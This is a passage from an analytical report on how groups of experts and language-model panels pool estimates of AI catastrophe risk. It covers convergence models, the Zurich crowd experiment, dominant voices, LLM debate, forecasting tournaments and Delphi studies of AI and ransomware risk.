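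Structuring a discussion seems to bring out more of the information that only one member has. In the studies that Mesmer-Magnus and DeChurch combined, structure included telling members to share information, asking them to review all of it before deciding, and using a format that made everyone take part. Structured groups shared more, with a correlation of 0.41. Cooperation correlated more strongly with sharing, at 0.57, but researchers usually measured it by asking members to rate it afterward, and people who have just heard a lot of useful information will probably rate their discussion as more cooperative.

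The evidence on disagreement is mixed. Stasser and Titus found that groups split between B and C chose A no more often than groups that leaned towards B, though they had expected the split groups to examine the facts more thoroughly and discover A's merits. All seven groups that chose A when information was divided among members had at least two members who preferred A from the start. However, *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations* (Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues, 2006) presents dissent as an aid to good decisions. *Decision Making in Small Groups* (Klocke, 2007) reports one of that study's findings, that groups were more likely to find the right answer when they introduced and repeated more information. A fact that one person mentions once is easy to ignore, so a facilitator could keep a written list of such facts and return to each one before the final estimates.

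Familiarity among participants may also help. Gruenfeld, Mannix and Neale, in *Group composition and decision making*, gave groups of three a crime to solve. Groups of strangers were the most likely to identify the culprit when everybody had the same clues. When some clues were known to only one member, groups that included people who knew each other did best. Strangers tended to combine their opinions, while acquaintances pooled their information. The labs' estimators might therefore do better if they worked together on less important questions first.

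Some ways to help groups share information take little effort. Members are more likely to mention facts that only they know if someone asks them to recall the relevant information before the meeting, and it also helps to tell them what each of the others is an expert in. *Why Groups Fail to Share Information Effectively* draws on a 2004 review by Wittenbaum and colleagues for both remedies. A facilitator can also set aside time for new facts before anyone argues about conclusions. In the hidden-profile task used for *Group identification drives brain integration for collective performance*, members read their clues, share their private ones in a separate stage, and only then discuss the case and decide.

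The labs have a large advantage over the students because they can bring their test reports to the discussion. Stasser and Titus collected the candidate descriptions before discussion began, so the students had to rely on memory. A shared evidence file like SHELF's goes further by giving every lab, before anyone speaks, facts that only one lab knew. Fully informed groups chose much better in the 1985 study, which suggests how much this could help. The file has to be short enough to read properly, since Stasser and Titus suspected that even their fully informed students had more facts than they could handle. It also works only if each lab is willing to include its most important evidence.

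## Lost independence, empty convergence and dominant voices

Estimates can also converge when nobody has shared any evidence. Suppose each of the four labs sees the others' figures, without reasons, and moves its own estimate towards them. The labs then agree more closely, but each lab's error depends partly on its rivals' errors.

### Moving halfway to the mean

In the model that the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each estimator looks at everyone's figures and moves to a weighted average of them, keeping some weight on their own. They then repeat this with the revised figures. Becker, Almaatouq and Horvát (2021), in *Network Structures of Collective Intelligence*, explain that under broad conditions the group settles on a single figure, a weighted average of the first estimates. Estimators have more influence on that figure if more people listen to them, if those people trust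 them more, or if they hold more firmly to their own view.

In the simplest case, everyone moves halfway to the group's mean. The four unbiased estimators from the error formula for averages each have an expected squared error of 1, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two errors. Their mean has an expected squared error of 0.475. After the move, each estimator's error is half their old error plus half the mean's error, so their expected squared error is (1 + 2 × 0.475 + 0.475)/4, or 0.61. The expected product of two different estimators' errors is (0.3 + 2 × 0.475 + 0.475)/4, or 0.43. Dividing the second result by the first, before rounding, shows that the correlation has risen from 0.3 to 0.71.

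The table continues the process for three rounds. Spread here means the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Rounds of revision | Squared error of one estimator | Correlation between errors | Spread compared with the start | Squared error of the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.30 | 100% | 0.475 |
| 1 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 50% | 0.475 |
| 2 | 0.51 | 0.91 | 25% | 0.475 |
| 3 | 0.48 | 0.98 | 12.5% | 0.475 |

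The moves up and down cancel out, so the mean and its error stay the same, although the estimators' errors are now far from independent. The individual errors shrink just enough to offset the higher correlation, so a rise in correlation after a discussion does not by itself show that the pool has got worse.

Individual error falls by 39% in the first round, although nobody has learned anything except the other estimates. An experiment that finds people more accurate after an exchange may have measured only this effect. In *Modelling Influence and Opinion Evolution in Online Collective Behaviour*, people in groups of six judged proportions three times and saw the others' answers in between. Their median error, on a scale from 0 to 100, fell from 11.9 to 10.0 and then to 9.8. Most of the improvement came in the first revision, as in the table, and the groups' means could have been just as inaccurate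 at the end as at the start.

The narrower spread makes the mean look more reliable than it is. An outsider who thought the four estimates were independent would estimate the mean's expected squared error by dividing their variance by four. That gives 0.175 before the revision, already far below the true value of 0.475, and 0.044 after one round.

The four labs' figures show how this could mislead a regulator. If each lab moves halfway to the mean of their log-odds, the estimates of 0.1%, 0.4%, 1% and 3% become 0.24%, 0.49%, 0.77% and 1.3%. The log-odds mean is still 0.59%, but the range is narrower. A true risk of 2% would fall inside the original range but outside the new one, so a regulator who used the new range to judge what was plausible would wrongly rule it out.

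### The Zurich experiment

Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested whether this happens with real people. They put 144 students at ETH Zurich into 12 groups of 12 and asked each group six questions about Swiss geography and crime, such as how many murders the authorities had registered in 2006. The students answered each question five times. They saw nobody else's answers for two questions, the group's mean answer from the previous round for another two, and all 12 answers from every earlier round for the other two. They sat in separate cubicles, could not talk, and earned money for answers close to the truth.

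A few students gave answers that were far too high, so the ordinary mean was a poor summary. For Switzerland's population density, the true figure was 184 people per square kilometre, but the mean of all first answers was 2,644. The researchers therefore used the geometric mean, which is found by averaging the logarithms of the answers and converting the result back, and which was 132 for this question.

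Seeing other people's answers greatly reduced the spread within groups but did not significantly reduce the error of the geometric mean. It also left the truth nearer the edge of the group's range. The researchers measured this by counting how many of the 12 answers lay on each side of the truth and taking the smaller number, so a group scored 6 if the truth lay in the middle and 0 if it lay outside the range. Groups that saw others' answers scored about one point lower than groups that did not. Their members nevertheless became more confident than students who had answered alone.

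The paper's title is stronger than its accuracy results support. The groups' error fell slightly after they saw others' answers, especially when they saw the mean. But the range of opinion, which had shown outsiders how uncertain the group was, narrowed. Lorenz and colleagues add that the harm was smaller on easier questions and among more confident people.

### Replies to the Zurich experiment

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron report that Farrell, in a 2011 letter, compared what the students would have earned before and after the exchange and concluded that social influence had helped them by narrowing the spread of their estimates. This is compatible with the original findings. As with Brier scores, the members' average squared error equals the squared error of their mean plus the variance of their estimates, so if the variance falls and the mean's error stays the same, the members become more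 accurate on average.

Gürçay, Mellers and Baron (2014), in *The Power of Social Influence on Estimation Accuracy*, ran an experiment with 16 general-knowledge questions. About 90 students answered twice alone. Two other sets of similar size answered alone, discussed each question for 90 seconds in online groups of eight to ten, and then answered again privately. Those who talked improved on 12 of the 16 questions, whether their pay depended on their own accuracy or the group's, while those who worked alone improved on none. Those who talked did not consistently become more confident, unlike the Zurich students.

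Gürçay and colleagues also reanalysed the Zurich data. They measured error as the plain distance from the truth, without logarithms, and used statistical tests that they considered more powerful. On this analysis, the exchange had helped in Zurich too. They conclude that the benefits of sharing information outweighed the harm from more dependent errors.

Their main tests cannot establish that, because they compare individuals' errors, which would fall even if the group's mean stayed equally wrong. When Becker and colleagues later examined the same discussions, they found that the group's mean had moved closer to the truth in only 55% of cases, which could be chance. Gürçay and colleagues also showed that a rule much like DeGroot's could reproduce the individual gains. The rule moved each person's estimate towards the group's median, but moved it less if the person was more confident. Its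 predictions were more accurate than the first estimates on 15 of the 16 questions. Because the rule uses no information from the conversation, the gains are weak evidence that the students learned from each other's reasons.

Another reply, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (Mavrodiev, Tessone and Schweitzer, 2012), simulated 100 people, each drawn towards the group's mean and back towards their own first estimate. When the two pulls are equally strong, everyone ends up halfway between the group's mean and their own first estimate, as in the example with four estimators. Mavrodiev and colleagues say that the Zurich groups' error had increased, though Lorenz and colleagues report a slight fall. The simulation's main result is that social influence can help or harm, depending on where the group starts.

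This happens because people in the simulation, like some of the Zurich students, move towards the ordinary mean, while the researchers score the geometric mean. Likewise, if the labs all move halfway to their ordinary mean of 1.1%, their estimates become 0.61%, 0.76%, 1.1% and 2.1%. The ordinary mean stays the same, but the log-odds mean rises from 0.59% to 1.0%. That brings it closer to the true risk if the true risk is 1%, but further away if it is 0.5%.

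In the simulation, groups that started well below the truth improved, and groups that started above it got worse. Groups that started slightly below it improved under mild influence but overshot under strong influence. The geometric mean of the Zurich students' first answers was too low on all six questions, and Lorenz and colleagues had suggested that an upward drift explained the small gain in accuracy. The labs could reduce such drift by showing estimators the same type of average that will produce the final figure.

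### Networks of equals

Influence without new evidence can still improve the mean if the better-informed estimators revise least, as when Labs C and D kept their estimates in the Delphi example. In a 2017 experiment by Becker and other colleagues, people saw their contacts' estimates and could revise their own twice. Some were in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, and others were in star-shaped networks where everyone saw one central person's estimate. Becker and colleagues reported that the groups with equal numbers of contacts moved towards the estimates of their more accurate members, who revised less. The star-shaped groups moved towards the central person's estimate, whether or not it was accurate.

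It's uncertain how often groups of equals improve in this way. Becker and colleagues combined three earlier experiments in which people exchanged only numbers, including the one in Zurich, and found that the group's mean improved in 61% of cases. In their later experiment it improved in 45 of 100 cases, which is no better than chance. Groups were more likely to improve the less their more accurate members changed their estimates.

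A link between accuracy and small revisions can also arise without anyone knowing how good their estimate is. Gürçay and colleagues found that the most accurate member of a group changed less than the others on 12 of 16 questions. But someone whose first estimate is near the group's median has only a short way to move, and when the median is nearly right, that person is also among the most accurate. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes using people's resistance to influence to improve a group's estimate. This would work only if people resist because they know more, and they may resist for other reasons.

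DeGroot's model is also too simple to describe every group. In *Social Influence and the Collective Dynamics of Opinion Formation*, Moussaïd, Kämmer and colleagues (2013) studied how 59 people revised their answers after seeing someone else's answer and level of confidence. In a model built from those observations, group opinions sometimes converge and sometimes split. Labs that disagree after several rounds may still have considered one another's estimates.

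### Debate among language models

Research on language models has found a similar result for debates about questions with a fixed set of answers. In these debates, several models, or copies of one model, answer a question, read each other's answers and answer again. *Debate or Vote* (Choi and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each participant has some degree of belief in each possible answer, and that this belief grows whenever another participant gives that answer. If a participant's belief in the correct answer equals the average belief of those it listens to, its expected belief after the next round is unchanged, a pattern mathematicians call a martingale.

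An urn with three white balls and two black ones illustrates this. A ball is drawn at random and returned with another of the same colour. The share of white balls has a 60% chance of rising from 60% to 67% and a 40% chance of falling to 50%, so the expected share is still 60%. Over many draws, the share may drift far towards either colour, just as a debate may end in firm agreement on a right or a wrong answer, but on average such a debate moves no closer to the right one.

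Choi and colleagues conclude that most of the gain from using several models comes from a majority vote on the answers, which needs no debate. In their experiments, average belief in the correct answer stayed roughly flat over the rounds of debate.

Later papers show how debate can avoid the martingale result. In *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, participants give more weight to confident answers, and expected belief in the truth rises as long as confidence correlates with correctness. More varied first answers also help, because at least one is more likely to be correct. *Learning from Self-Debate* trains models to judge the arguments privately instead of just counting answers, which helps if those judgments tend to favour the truth. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* cites both the martingale result and a proof by Hu and colleagues (2025) that debate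 can beat a majority vote under other conditions.

The two theories make different assumptions, so both can be right. The martingale result holds when an answer's influence depends only on how many participants give it. Debate works only if something else favours correct answers, such as a good argument or well-founded confidence. Four labs that exchange only numbers are close to meeting the martingale condition, but it no longer holds if they also share a test report that changes minds for good reason.

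### One influential estimator

In DeGroot's model, a dominant voice is an estimator with an unusually large weight in the final figure. The labs might listen more to one estimator because of rank, eloquence, persistence or sheer volume of talk. If the weights are w₁ to w₄ and add up to 1, the expected squared error of the weighted mean of four equally accurate, unbiased estimators is

s²(r + (1 − r)(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²))

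With equal weights and the same values as before, this is 0.475. If one estimator has a weight of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, it rises to 0.66, because the others' errors can no longer cancel much of the dominant one's. But if the dominant estimator's typical error is half the size of the others', equal weights give 0.37 and the unequal weights give 0.23, so the group does better by giving that estimator more weight.

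A dominant estimator who knows no more than anyone else can still improve the group's estimate if the mean is a poor starting point. The table shows how the labs' ordinary mean changes if one lab gets 40% of the weight and the other three get 20% each.

| Lab with 40% of the weight | Weighted mean | Better than equal weights if the true risk is 0.5%? | Better if the true risk is 2%? |
|---|---|---|---|
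| None | 1.13% | – | – |
| Lab A | 0.92% | Yes | No |
| Lab B | 0.98% | Yes | No |
| Lab C | 1.10% | Yes | No |
| Lab D | 1.50% | No | Yes |

Three labs' estimates are below the mean and one is above it. If discussion makes a random lab dominant, the pooled estimate falls three times out of four. This helps if the true risk is below the mean. But if the true risk is above the mean and only one lab has noticed, the dominant lab will usually be one that hasn't, and the pooled estimate will give too little weight to the warning.

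Becker and colleagues turn this into a general rule. If influence is unrelated to accuracy, discussion should improve a group's mean when more than half of the first estimates lie on the same side of the mean as the truth, and worsen it when fewer than half do. The rule assumes that the influential person shifts the mean only moderately, since an extreme estimate on the correct side could pull the mean past the truth.

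They tested the rule with 4,000 people recruited online. Groups of 20 either chatted about a question for three minutes or exchanged only numbers over several rounds. Discussion improved the group's mean in 69% of cases when most first estimates were on the same side as the truth, and in 40% when most were on the other side. In the discussions Gürçay and colleagues recorded, the figures were 66% and 36%. The majority's position made little difference when people exchanged only numbers.

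The groups were also more likely to improve if the person who sent the most messages had started on the same side of the mean as the truth. Talkative people were influential, but the correlation between talkativeness and accuracy was close to zero. If dominance is the cause, the majority's position should matter more in groups where a few people do most of the talking. The study found this pattern, but it was too weak to rule out chance, so this part of the explanation remains uncertain. The participants were anonymous strangers, and rank might make influence more unequal in a real committee.

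Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reach a similar conclusion by looking at how the first estimates are distributed. A few extremely high estimates pull the ordinary mean far from the truth. Giving extra weight to almost any one person then tends to move the mean closer to the truth, because that person's estimate probably isn't one of the extreme ones. Their reanalysis of four experiments with 2,885 participants found that groups were more likely to improve after interacting when their first estimates were skewed in this way. When the first estimates were more symmetric, groups did better if everyone had an equal say.

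This is a weak argument for tolerating a dominant lab. Almaatouq and colleagues measure how often unequal influence beats equal influence, which they acknowledge is different from comparing average errors. A procedure that is slightly better in most cases and disastrous in a few would do well on their measure but would be a poor choice for an irreversible step. Much of the advantage also comes from correcting the ordinary mean, and another formula can do that without giving anyone extra influence. On the log-odds scale, two of the four labs are below the mean and two are above it, so a randomly chosen dominant lab would be as likely to pull the mean in the wrong direction as in the right one.

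### Confidence, status and accuracy

Among forecasters in IDEA's tournament who had answered at least 20 questions, Hanea and colleagues found no significant correlation between the width of a person's ranges and either their Brier score or their calibration. Deferring to confident or senior people would make sense if they were usually more accurate, but the forecasters who gave narrower ranges were not reliably more accurate.

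Only 53 people had answered that many questions, so the analysis could have missed a modest link. Giving a narrow range also differs from sounding confident in a meeting. But the result agrees with earlier findings that self-ratings did not identify the better estimators among Dalkey's students or the Australian defence specialists.

Hanea and colleagues also noticed that people who took a more active part in the discussion made better forecasts but did not reliably give narrower ranges. They speculate that ranges narrowed after the discussion because people had seen each other's ranges, not because of anything anyone said. If so, the forecasters became more confident for much the same reason as the Zurich students.

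Hanea and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Burgman and others, *Expert status and performance*, to support the view that the only way to tell in advance whose judgment deserves more weight is to test people on similar questions. They see good reasons not to weight experts by self-ratings, colleagues' ratings or citation counts. For the labs, this means that neither a company's fame nor its representative's seniority is a sound reason to move towards its estimate.

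### What anonymity, private estimates and speaking order can do

Anonymity mainly limits the influence of status, since estimators cannot defer to a famous lab if they don't know which estimate is its own. It does much less to limit other kinds of dominance. The people in Becker's chat groups were strangers to each other, but the most talkative still swayed the result. Gürçay and colleagues cite Bolger and Wright's warning that expressions of confidence can also reveal something about a person's identity. Anonymity also does not prevent convergence, which occurred in Zurich even though the students never learned who had given which answer.

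Private second estimates let people disagree without doing so in public. A junior scientist can appear to agree in the meeting and still write down 3% afterwards. But private estimates cannot undo influence that has already changed someone's mind. In separate studies, Lorenz, Gürçay and Becker and their colleagues all collected revised estimates privately, and participants had still moved towards the group or its most talkative member.

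Private first estimates are the better protection against false certainty because they show how far apart the estimators were before they influenced one another. The facilitator can publish that first spread beside the final figure, so that a regulator sees that the labs began between 0.1% and 3% and finished between 0.24% and 1.3%. The narrower range may be justified if the labs exchanged strong evidence in between, but the facilitator would need to know why each lab changed its estimate.

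Making first estimates in private also stops the order of speaking from deciding the result. Suppose instead that the labs announce their estimates one at a time, and each lab after the first moves halfway towards the average of the figures already announced. The first speaker's original estimate then has a weight of 55% in the final mean, and the last speaker's has only 12.5%. The mean is 0.65% if the labs speak in order from A to D, and 1.9% if they speak from D to A. With a limit of 1%, the order of speaking would decide whether the run could start.

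Researchers who had people make estimates in sequence have reached different conclusions about how much seeing earlier estimates harms accuracy. In *The Wisdom and Persuadability of Threads*, Engelhardt, Hendricks and Stærk-Østergaard (2020) asked more than 6,000 people, one after another, to guess the number of dots in images. People tended to guess too low when there were many dots. Seeing the nine most recent guesses reduced this error, and the median was statistically indistinguishable from the true number even for 1,097 dots. When people saw only the highest guesses so far, the median became much too high. Frey and van de Rijt reach the less favourable conclusion stated in their title, *Social Influence Undermines the Wisdom of the Crowd in Sequential Decision Making*.

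The dot experiment suggests that estimators should see all the estimates, because a selection can mislead them. A facilitator who opened the meeting with only the most alarming or most reassuring figure could pull everyone towards it. Showing all four sealed estimates at once avoids this. The labs still have to give their reasons in some order, so the facilitator could draw lots or ask the most senior people to speak last.

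Changing the order doesn't stop one person from talking more than everybody else. To keep the benefits of discussion with less risk, Becker and colleagues recommend having everyone participate equally, or dividing a large panel into small overlapping groups so that no single person reaches all of it. Their experiment did not test either method. A panel with only one estimator from each lab is too small to divide, so its facilitator would have to limit speaking time.

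## Deliberation about AI risk: what the studies found

Since 2022, several teams have used similar procedures to estimate risks from AI. Their studies show how much people change their estimates after exchanging reasons, and why they still disagree. Researchers can check an estimate of starfish or murders against a count, but nobody can yet check these estimates against a catastrophe, so the studies can't show whether the people who changed their estimates became more accurate.

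### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who had good records on short-range questions, and 89 experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. They worked in teams over four stages and wrote rationales for one another. The institute offered bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive rationales and accurately predicted what others would forecast. According to *The Extinction Tournament*, a commentary on the results, the plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to lead both groups to the same good predictions.

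Experts and superforecasters did not converge. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* gives the median expert's forecast as a 20% chance of a global catastrophe by 2100 and a 6% chance of human extinction, compared with 9% and 1% for the median superforecaster. These figures cover all causes, and the groups disagreed most about AI. Few people changed their minds, even among the most active participants, so the medians before the exchange were probably close to these figures.

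The wording of the question may affect such figures more than discussion does. When the institute surveyed the public, people who answered in odds ("1 in X") gave extinction risks about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. When a reader of the announcement asked whether percentages had also inflated the participants' estimates, an employee of the institute replied, in a personal capacity, that the effect was probably smaller for experts with settled views and for superforecasters used to probabilities. That is plausible but untested, and even a much smaller effect could matter to the four labs. If Lab A estimates in odds and Lab D in percentages, some of the gap between 0.1% and 3% may come from the format.

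### Why so few people changed their minds

Participants who commented on the announcement mostly blamed the procedure. They had communicated through written comment threads, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply and forgetting their own reasoning in the meantime. The same person spent about 90 minutes on a single pandemic forecast, found other people's hasty notes hard to read, and felt no connection to a team of a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another had wanted to set up calls to explore disagreements. A third suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. Many participants also dropped out, including 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters, according to one reader.

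The institute's findings suggest that procedure was only part of the problem. People who gave higher risk estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for nuclear and biological weapons. A general belief about how dangerous the world is would explain that pattern, which evidence about AI systems would not.

The people most and least worried about AI also agreed surprisingly well on 45 shorter-run indicators, according to a passage that one reader quotes from the full report. They expected a similar near future but disagreed about what would follow, so exchanging facts about the next few years would do little to bring them together.

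### An adversarial collaboration

In a later, smaller project, the institute asked people who disagreed about AI risk to work together to understand why, a method called adversarial collaboration. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports on the 22 participants. The "concerned" group, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower. Both groups encountered a great deal of new information and contrary opinion, but their beliefs changed little, so the tournament's slow comment threads can't be the only reason people's views moved so little there.

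Two groups can both apply Bayes' rule correctly to the same evidence and get no closer to agreement. Suppose both see a test result that is five times as likely if the danger is real as if it isn't. The concerned group's estimate rises from 20% to 56%, and the sceptics' rises from 0.12% to 0.6%. The gap grows from 20 percentage points to 55, though it stays the same on the log-odds scale. To move from 0.12% to 20%, the sceptics would need evidence about 200 times as likely if the danger is real. The groups can converge only if they read some evidence differently at first and then settle which reading is right, or if one group gives up its starting point.

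When estimates are this divided, the pooled result also depends heavily on the formula. The ordinary mean of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, while the log-odds mean is 1.7%. The median of a mixed panel depends largely on which side has more members. Rosenberg and colleagues chose people who disagreed, so the gap doesn't show how far apart a typical group of experts would be.

### What the resolved questions show

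By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. The table gives the average probability each group assigned to the actual outcome. The first three rows are tests of language models in competition mathematics, general knowledge and understanding long texts.

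| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better on all four questions, but this gives only limited support to their higher estimates of AI risk. All four questions concern the same rapid improvement in AI, so the results are closer to one piece of evidence than to four. On climate technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Perhaps experts generally expect too much progress in their own fields, and AI was an exception.

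Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters in both groups did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of the participants' forecasts required no persuasion and improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individual performance, which is a large gain.

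Forecasters' short-run accuracy had no clear relationship with their beliefs about long-term risk, and all the correlations were close to zero. If the same holds for the labs, scoring their teams on questions about next year's models would not show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust. More of the tournament's questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Experts gave this a 9% chance and superforecasters 1%.

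### Nine experts on ransomware

Questions about 2100 leave a lot of room for different starting points. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, narrowed the question by dividing one kind of harm into steps and asking about each. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built nine models of cyberattacks and had nine cybersecurity experts estimate how much AI would add to the risk in one of them, a ransomware scenario. Each model multiplies the number of attackers, the attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success and the damage per success.

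The experts saw baseline figures for a world without AI assistance. They then estimated how those figures would change if attackers had AI systems that could solve increasingly difficult hacking tasks. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* that the two rounds of estimates followed the IDEA protocol.

Estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, stayed much further apart than estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability cannot exceed 100%, whereas a count has no upper limit. Disagreement also grew with the difficulty of the tasks that the AI could supposedly solve. The model multiplies its parts, so these differences compound. If two experts agree on the chance of success, but one gives figures twice as high for attackers, attempts and damage, that expert's estimate of total harm is eight times as high.

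In *Scalable Delphi*, Lorenz and Fritz (2026) later analysed the experts' worksheets. On their measure, the spread of the human estimates fell by about a quarter between rounds, from 0.73 to 0.55. At the highest level of AI capability, the median final estimates were 30 attackers, compared with a baseline of 10, and 400 attempts per attacker, compared with 200. There is no record of real attacks under these assumptions to check the estimates against, so the smaller spread could reflect better understanding or only conformity.

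The written rationales give little help in deciding which it was. Lorenz and Fritz used a language model to label the reasoning in each one. In about two-thirds of the human rationales, the experts expressed real uncertainty. In a third they reasoned from the attacker's side, and in a quarter they named a technical limit on what AI could do. The experts' estimates had moved towards the panel's average, but fewer than 1% of their rationales mentioned that average or the feedback, so they apparently followed the group without writing it down.

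The labels also explained less than 2% of the variation in estimates, beyond what the question and the panel explained. Two experts could name the same obstacles and still give very different numbers. The human rationales averaged only 234 characters, about two sentences, which leaves little room to explain a number.

An earlier SaferAI study, which also used IDEA, shows how much the choice of experts can matter. Two human panels estimated how likely attackers would be to develop malware successfully with AI systems of five capability levels, starting from 25% without AI help. Both panels gave higher estimates for more capable systems, but one panel's estimates were systematically lower. Lorenz and Fritz calculate an average difference of 16.6 percentage points. The spread of estimates within one panel would not have shown that another group of experts, using the same procedure, would give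 such different answers.

### A Delphi study with 272 experts

A much larger panel might avoid this dependence on a few people. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries for a Delphi study of 24 AI risks. Nine of the experts worked at frontier AI companies. The panel rated how severe each risk was, who was vulnerable to it and who was responsible for addressing it. For most questions, experts rated only risks within their expertise, so the number of raters ranged from 34 to 163.

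The three rounds took place in September, October and November 2025. Between rounds, the experts received histograms of the ratings, other participants' anonymized comments, and summaries, some written by a language model. The survey pre-filled each person's earlier answers, which saves time but also makes it easy to leave an answer unchanged without reconsidering it. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds, a drop-out rate of 21%.

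Each expert rated severity by dividing 100 percentage points among five levels, from negligible to catastrophic. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 for some of the risks. "Business as usual" assumes no new AI-specific precautions, and "pragmatic mitigations" assumes that governments and organisations take cost-effective ones.

| Risk | Business as usual | Pragmatic mitigations |
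|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Centralisation of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% |

These percentages are far higher than the tournament's, mainly because Saeri and colleagues set a much lower threshold for catastrophe. They counted more than a million deaths, losses of over $100 billion or comparable damage to institutions, while the tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Saeri and colleagues put forecasting tournaments' estimates for 2030 at 0.01% to 0.35%. A cyberattack costing $100 billion would be terrible but not irreversible, so the labs could not use the 21.5% figure to decide on an irreversible step.

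The figures are also means, and the experts disagreed most about the extreme outcomes. If nine in ten experts gave a risk 3% and the tenth gave it 75%, the mean would be 10.2% and the median 3%. A reader also can't combine the figures into an overall probability of catastrophe. Under business as usual, the experts gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. If each of the 18 had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the probability of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they always occurred together, it would be 10%. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask the experts for this probability, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

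They defined consensus only for the ratings of vulnerability and responsibility, which used a five-point scale. At least 90% of answers had to be within one point of the median and more than 60% exactly on it, though the supplement gives the second threshold as 50%. Among ratings with a median of "extremely vulnerable", 81% reached consensus, compared with 14% of those with a median of "moderately vulnerable".

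The definition may account for part of that difference. If the median is 5, the top of the scale, about half of the experts must have answered 5, so the second condition is nearly met. With a median of 3, the share who chose the median can be much smaller. If the answers are split evenly among 2, 3 and 4, for example, all of them are within one point of the median, but only a third are equal to it.

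Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so the consensus figures show only how much the experts agreed at the end. Much of that agreement may already have existed in September. The experts also reached no consensus on priorities. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, the most common choice, weapons and cyberattacks, appeared on only 27% of the lists.

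Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey about AI risk may be unusually worried about it, and that specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters. A larger panel would not remove these shared biases.

### Panels of language models

A three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Few people know enough about both AI and a specific danger such as ransomware, so SaferAI tried using language models as additional estimators. Lorenz and Fritz developed the same idea into a fully automated procedure called Scalable Delphi.

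One language model plays all the experts. For the cybersecurity questions, the researchers gave it five personas in turn, including a malware analyst, a former intelligence analyst and a compliance officer. Every persona receives the same evidence, and a language model also acts as facilitator, summarising the answers between rounds. Repeating the ransomware study with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 took 11 minutes and cost about $11.

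Lorenz and Fritz first compared the panels' estimates with known answers. They withheld one AI agent's success rate on a set of hacking tasks and asked the personas to estimate it from other results. Across three sets of tasks, the average error for GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points. Averaging the other results gave errors of 12 to 20 points. This shows that the models can use relevant evidence well. The comparison doesn't test Delphi, because the personas answered only once and received no feedback.

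The second check compared the model panels with human experts, whose own accuracy is unknown. On the earlier malware questions, GPT-5.1's panel differed from one of the two human panels by an average of 5.0 points, much less than the human panels differed from each other. On the ransomware questions, the models' probabilities were also close to the human ones, but their quantity estimates were not. The table shows the final medians at the highest level of AI capability. The last two columns show the product of the first two and how it compares with the baseline.

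| | Attackers | Attempts per attacker per year | Total attempts | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline without AI | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | – |
| Human experts | 30 | 400 | 12,000 | 6 times |
| GPT-5.1 panel | 27 | 310 | 8,370 | 4 times |
| Claude Opus 4.1 panel | 175 | 900 | 157,500 | 79 times |

The Opus panel expected about 19 times as many attacks as the GPT-5.1 panel, although both cited similar obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market. SaferAI's own simulated experts may have erred in the opposite direction from Opus. Murray, Quarks and colleagues found that these simulated experts closely followed the human experts on probabilities but often gave much lower quantities, predicted less total risk and expressed less uncertainty. When such a panel estimates a quantity with no upper limit, the result may depend largely on which model is used.

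Lorenz and Fritz also tested a panel on how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea level, which 22 specialists had estimated several years earlier. For 2050 under strong warming, both models' medians were about 65 millimetres, roughly half the specialists' median of 120.

### How feedback removed a correct answer

One question in the ransomware study shows how an exchange can go wrong. According to the worksheet, 30% of victims pay a ransom, and those who pay give $550,000 on average. Participants then had to give the average ransom. The human experts correctly took this to mean the average among victims who pay. In each of the two model panels, four of the five personas instead included the victims who pay nothing, which gives $165,000.

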